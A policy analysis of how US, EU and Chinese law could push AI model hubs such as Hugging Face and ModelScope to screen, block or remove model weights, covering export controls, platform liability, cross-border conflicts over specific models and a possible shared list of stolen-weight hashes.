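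Making models harder to get helps more against some harms than others. Many casual users make fake nude pictures of people they know, and most of them are probably not very determined, so a ban that makes the models hard to find could spare many victims even if every file survives somewhere. A well-funded criminal group or foreign intelligence service that wants stolen weights for hacking needs only one copy and a few rented servers, and it would not look for the weights on Hugging Face.

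## Which platforms does a country's law reach?

A screening duty binds only the platforms that a government can punish for ignoring it. A US law would bind the largest model hub and most of the big hosts outside China, but it would have much less power over Alibaba's ModelScope. Chinese law would bind ModelScope but have much less power over platforms outside China. Few of the large platforms are based in the European Union, but it regulates any service offered to its residents.

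### Who owns the hubs and hosts

| Hub | Owner and country | Documented checks on uploaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Independent US company, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | Malware, unsafe pickle files, leaked passwords |
| Kaggle | Google, US | None for users' models |
| PyTorch Hub | PyTorch Foundation, US | Stores no models, links to GitHub |
| Civitai | Independent US company | Blocklist of banned models |
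| ModelScope | Alibaba, China | Unclear |
| OpenCSG | Chinese company of the same name | Unclear |

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that European regulators may be harder to satisfy than American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer.

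Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would change little about which law applies, since both companies are American. It would give governments more leverage, because Nvidia needs US licences to sell advanced chips abroad and has a business in China that Hugging Face lacks.

China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. People there use ModelScope or unofficial mirror sites, but Chinese developers still publish on Hugging Face to reach users in other countries.

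Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks are American hosts. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run the best-known Chinese clouds and also have data centres abroad. Europe has smaller providers, such as OVHcloud and Scaleway in France. The same model often runs on hosts in several countries. Zhipu (Z.ai) sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

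### United States

US export rules cover technology and software that leave the country or reach a foreign national, but not anything already published. The regulations treat a file as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A licence requirement could hardly keep a file from a foreign government if anybody can download it, and requiring a licence to publish would raise the First Amendment problem that Bernstein's encryption case exposed. A hub can therefore offer an ordinary open-weight model worldwide without an export licence. A model that it releases only to approved people is not published, so a new control could cover it.

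The definition of "published" does not expressly require that the person who posted the file had the right to do so. A thief who put stolen weights on a hub might have broken the export rules by sending them abroad before they were published. But on a literal reading, the weights would count as published once they were on the hub, and the hub could argue that the rules no longer covered them. A law that created a reference list would need to close this gap.

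The government also has no obvious power to stop Americans from downloading foreign models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) doubts that a download ban would be lawful and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The supply-chain powers that the Commerce Department considered using against Chinese models come from the same emergency statute.

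Whether weights count as informational materials is an open question. Congress could avoid the question by passing a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Copyright law protects hosts whether or not they monitor what users upload, and courts have taken a narrow view of what counts as knowing about infringement. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a platform loses protection if it knew about particular infringing files or deliberately avoided finding out. General awareness that users infringe is not enough. Hugging Face can therefore suspect that some of its three million models are stolen without having to search for them.

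One clause of the same law could cover model fingerprints. It requires hosts to accommodate "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify their works, if owners and platforms agreed on those measures in an open, cross-industry process. The clause dates from 1998, and the Copyright Office has yet to identify a measure that qualifies. Developers and hubs could try to agree on one for models, but it would help only if copyright protects weights.

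Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most civil claims over what their users post. If a criminal used a model from Hugging Face to write malware, and a victim sued the site for hosting the model, the site would probably ask a judge to dismiss the case under Section 230. The law does not apply to federal crimes, so it would not protect a hub that wilfully broke export law. It also does not apply to intellectual property claims, so a developer could still sue for copyright infringement.

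Trade secrets, the best legal fit for stolen weights, are an exception. Congress specified in the 2016 federal trade-secret law that the law does not count as an intellectual property law under other statutes. For that reason, a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed a trade-secret claim in 2018 against Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. A developer suing a hub that refused to remove stolen weights could lose on the same grounds.

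Section 230's immunity may not cover an inference host, because the host's own machines generate the answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover generative AI, but the courts have not settled the point. The section also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so a US hub could start screening with little risk of lawsuits from people whose models it wrongly flagged.

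### European Union

The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers hosting services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. It reaches Hugging Face, and it would reach ModelScope if the site sought European users. A host is not liable for illegal material that it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly after finding out.

Anyone can send a notice through a system that the host must provide. The notice has to explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, usually include the sender's name and email address, and state that the sender believes the notice is accurate. Unlike US copyright law, these rules don't require the sender to own a right in the material or swear an oath. But a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A developer that sent the SHA-256 hash of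 its stolen weights and a court judgment against the thief would probably meet that standard, but one that claimed somebody's renamed fine-tune descended from its model might not.

A host that removes a model must tell the uploader why, including whether it used automated tools and in which countries the removal applies. Hubs above a certain size must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by software alone. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties to assess and reduce risks. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to The Indian Express, and hopes to reach 100 million. It is probably below the EU threshold now, though the 18 million may leave out visitors without accounts.

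Article 8 of the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or actively look for illegal activity. Whether fingerprint matching counts as general monitoring depends on which of two earlier judgments a court finds more similar.

The argument that screening uploads is general monitoring rests on *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music-rights society wanted a social network to filter its users' files for copyrighted works. The Court of Justice refused because the filter would have examined nearly everyone's files, in advance, at the company's expense and with no end date. Checking every upload to a model hub against a government's list would also mean examining everyone's files indefinitely, however short the list was.

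Supporters of screening would cite *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post and others like it. The EU's Court of Justice held that a judge may order a host to find and remove identical posts, and equivalent ones if the host does not have to assess the differences for itself. To carry out such an order, software would have to search many people's posts, but the Court did not consider this general monitoring because the host was looking for something a court had already identified. With a list of twenty fingerprints, a hub would also know in advance what it was looking for.

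The second argument seems stronger for exact copies and the first for altered ones, because only an altered copy requires the hub to make the kind of assessment that troubled the Court in *Poland v Parliament*. The form of the order also matters. An order to one hub about one stolen model looks like the Facebook case, while a standing duty on every hub to check a list that a ministry can keep adding to looks more like the filter the Court rejected.

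Article 7 lets hosts search voluntarily without losing their protection. The EU could also pass a separate law, as it did for copyright, and defend it before the Court.

The EU's AI Act deals with developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the Act exempts open-source providers from some duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

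If the Commission asked a Chinese company to withdraw an open model trained with 2×10²⁵ operations, the company could delete its own page on Hugging Face, but thousands of fine-tunes would remain. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, or about 7×10²⁴ operations here. Hardly any fine-tuners use that much, so the Commission could not send most of them the same request.

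Removing files would have to go through the hubs, and the AI Act does not change their protection under the Digital Services Act. A national authority could order a hub to remove particular files if a law made them illegal, but the withdrawal request is addressed only to the developer.

### China

Chinese law has no equivalent of Article 8's ban on general monitoring obligations. The Cybersecurity Law requires online services to block prohibited information when they find it, keep records and report it, and rules from 2020 require platforms to review what users publish. Services must also verify users' identities, usually through a phone number. If the Chinese government wanted ModelScope to compare uploads with a list, ModelScope could not use such a ban as a defence, and it would already know more about its uploaders than Hugging Face does.

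Beijing has begun to write something like a list. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

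- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures when the company exports it.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2×10²⁵ operations. Four models had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is the least clear, because the draft counts usage, safety and training efficiency among the measures and names no ranking body. A modest model ranked ninth on one leaderboard might therefore need a licence in March but not in May. A hub would have to ask the ministry which models the rule covers before it could compile a fixed set of fingerprints.

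Other entries depend on a model's training data, which nobody could check from the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the draft would prohibit exporting models that companies train on China's "core data", a category for the most sensitive state information, and offer as services. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence unless that data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met some further conditions.

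The draft treats the same listed model differently depending on how it goes abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers query it through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version runs on a foreign customer's device | Not an export of the model |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
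| A foreign company receives the weights | Export, licence required |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights were already public | Outside the controls |

China's exemption for online access is nearly the reverse of the US Commerce Department's position in June, which treated answering a foreigner's questions as an export. The Chinese ministry's published answers, collected in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), focus on whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's example of exempt access is a model that stays on servers in China. If the developer moved the weights to Singapore to answer customers faster, that would be an export even if the developer kept control of them.

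The ministry says automatic licences would let a company export almost as soon as it files. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* quotes the analyst Alex Colville, who questions what that means in practice and expects compliance work to delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign clouds. Under the draft, the duty would fall on the exporter, and hubs would not be required to search for anything.

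One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreigner or sell control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media would want to show the system working smoothly, but the account suggests that Beijing was not using registration to stop open releases.

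The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, treats the final scope as unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. Law firms sometimes post such notes weeks after writing them, so the two notes are weak evidence.

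### One hub and two governments

Kimi K3 is the most likely cause of a conflict. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling it from American models. China's commerce ministry flatly denied this and said that companies in both countries practise distillation (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Three US security agencies made a wider accusation against Chinese developers on 8 September, which Beijing also rejected (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

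If the US government put Moonshot's K3 on a reference list as an unlawful derivative and ordered US platforms to remove it, Hugging Face would have to obey or go to court. If it obeyed, Moonshot could sue it in China, where a 2021 law forbids organisations to help carry out foreign sanctions that discriminate against Chinese companies. Hugging Face probably has few assets in China for a court to seize, but Nvidia has more. Meanwhile, ModelScope would continue to offer the same files, and the Chinese government would have good reason to encourage it. Fingerprinting could not settle the dispute, because both sides agree on which file is K3 but disagree about how Moonshot made it.

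The demand could also come from Beijing. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times, far above the draft's threshold. If someone leaked one that Beijing had not approved for export, Alibaba could ask Hugging Face to remove it, possibly on copyright grounds. The Chinese export rule alone would give an American hub no legal reason to act, and some in Washington would welcome the model's spread.

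Hugging Face has already faced a small version of this choice. In late 2023 it removed several models that imitated President Xi Jinping's singing voice, including one named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use. A co-founder who removed one of them explained that the underlying voice software forbade political uses and that Hugging Face's terms forbade impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

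The removals came to light weeks after the company confirmed that China was blocking its site. They look like an attempt to please Beijing, but there is no public evidence that Beijing asked for anything. The Xi models may have drawn more complaints on a site that enforced its rules unevenly. If the company hoped the removals would get its site unblocked, they didn't. If a hub published its list and recorded who requested each entry, outsiders could at least tell political pressure from carelessness.

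### Blocking by country

A hub that receives conflicting demands can block downloads in just the country that objects, but it needs to know where each user is. In 2000, when a French court was considering whether to order Yahoo to keep Nazi memorabilia from French users, experts estimated that internet addresses would identify about 70% of them, and that also asking users their nationality would raise this to nearly 90%. Location data has improved since then, but users can still hide their country with a virtual private network.

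Blocking access to a model within one country works reasonably well when the government only wants to keep its own residents from using it. It doesn't keep the weights from a rival, because someone in Norway can download the file and upload it to ModelScope. Governments enforcing export controls therefore have reason to demand worldwide removal, which courts in other countries may resist.

In a 2017 trade-secret case, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company had sold products based on a rival's secrets. Later that year a federal court in California held that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with section 230. A Chinese order to delete a leaked Alibaba model worldwide would probably be unenforceable there too.

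### Pressure through chips, payments and ownership

A government that cannot give a platform orders may be able to put pressure on a company the platform depends on. Chips give the US its strongest leverage over hosts, and the November rule on remote access already uses them against data centres abroad. In principle, Washington could license chips only to data centres that agreed to screen models, if it had enough inspectors to check that they did. Chips give it less leverage over hubs, which mainly store files, and its leverage over hosts may also weaken if they can use Chinese chips instead. When DeepSeek released its latest large model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day, according to Sharma. Just Security argues that export controls still provide leverage at such chokepoints but cannot decide who leads in AI once open weights have spread.

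Payment companies can act faster than governments, and Civitai's ban on models of real people shows that they can get a hub to change its rules within weeks. They can do this without a statute, and they offer no appeal. But they have power only over sites that depend on card payments from the public, which ModelScope doesn't need because Alibaba can fund it from its cloud business.

Governments gain influence over a platform when it changes hands. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk interprets the new registration rule as extending export law to such cases, so that moving abroad would no longer put a company beyond Beijing's reach. US and European competition officials now have a similar chance to influence Hugging Face. They could ask for promises to treat rival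 chips equally, as they normally do. A promise to screen models would fit awkwardly into a competition case and would bind only Hugging Face.

All these kinds of pressure depend on one country controlling something that others need, and they give the others a reason to build their own. If a hub removed Chinese models to protect Nvidia's licences, Chinese developers would probably move to ModelScope, and their foreign users would follow.

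### An agreed international list

A shared list would let hubs in several countries refuse the same files, so a thief whose upload failed at Hugging Face could not turn to ModelScope instead. Child-protection hotlines already cooperate across borders because nearly every country outlaws child sexual abuse material. Countries have no comparable agreement on AI models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, finds no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly.

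The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on military and dual-use goods, is poorly suited to maintaining a list of controlled AI models. It works by consensus, its members include Russia but not China, and its software controls exempt anything in the public domain. China is building its own group, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese ministry promises easier technology exports among its members.

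Still, US and Chinese interests overlap a little. The Chinese draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and the US letters to Anthropic followed a report about finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry has also said that China wants to work with other countries against the uncontrolled spread of AI. Neither government wants criminals to have weights stolen from its leading companies.

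A workable list would therefore have to be very short. It could hold only the SHA-256 hashes of closed weights that a developer had reported stolen, which would require no agreement about what makes a model dangerous. It would also need to exclude any file that its own developer had published, which would keep disputes about distillation off the list. Otherwise, the United States could submit K3 as stolen property and China could respond by submitting an American model.

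Each country would also need a way to object, such as the one in the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content. Under that regulation, one member state can order a host in another to remove material within an hour. The host's own state then has 72 hours to examine the order and can cancel it if it seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. For stolen weights, the hub could withhold the file during that time.

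Such a list would miss altered copies. Catching those would require fingerprints of the weights, and developers would have to trust a body that included their rivals' governments to keep them. OpenAI or Alibaba might trust a clearing house in a country with no leading AI company, but neither has an obvious reason to volunteer first.
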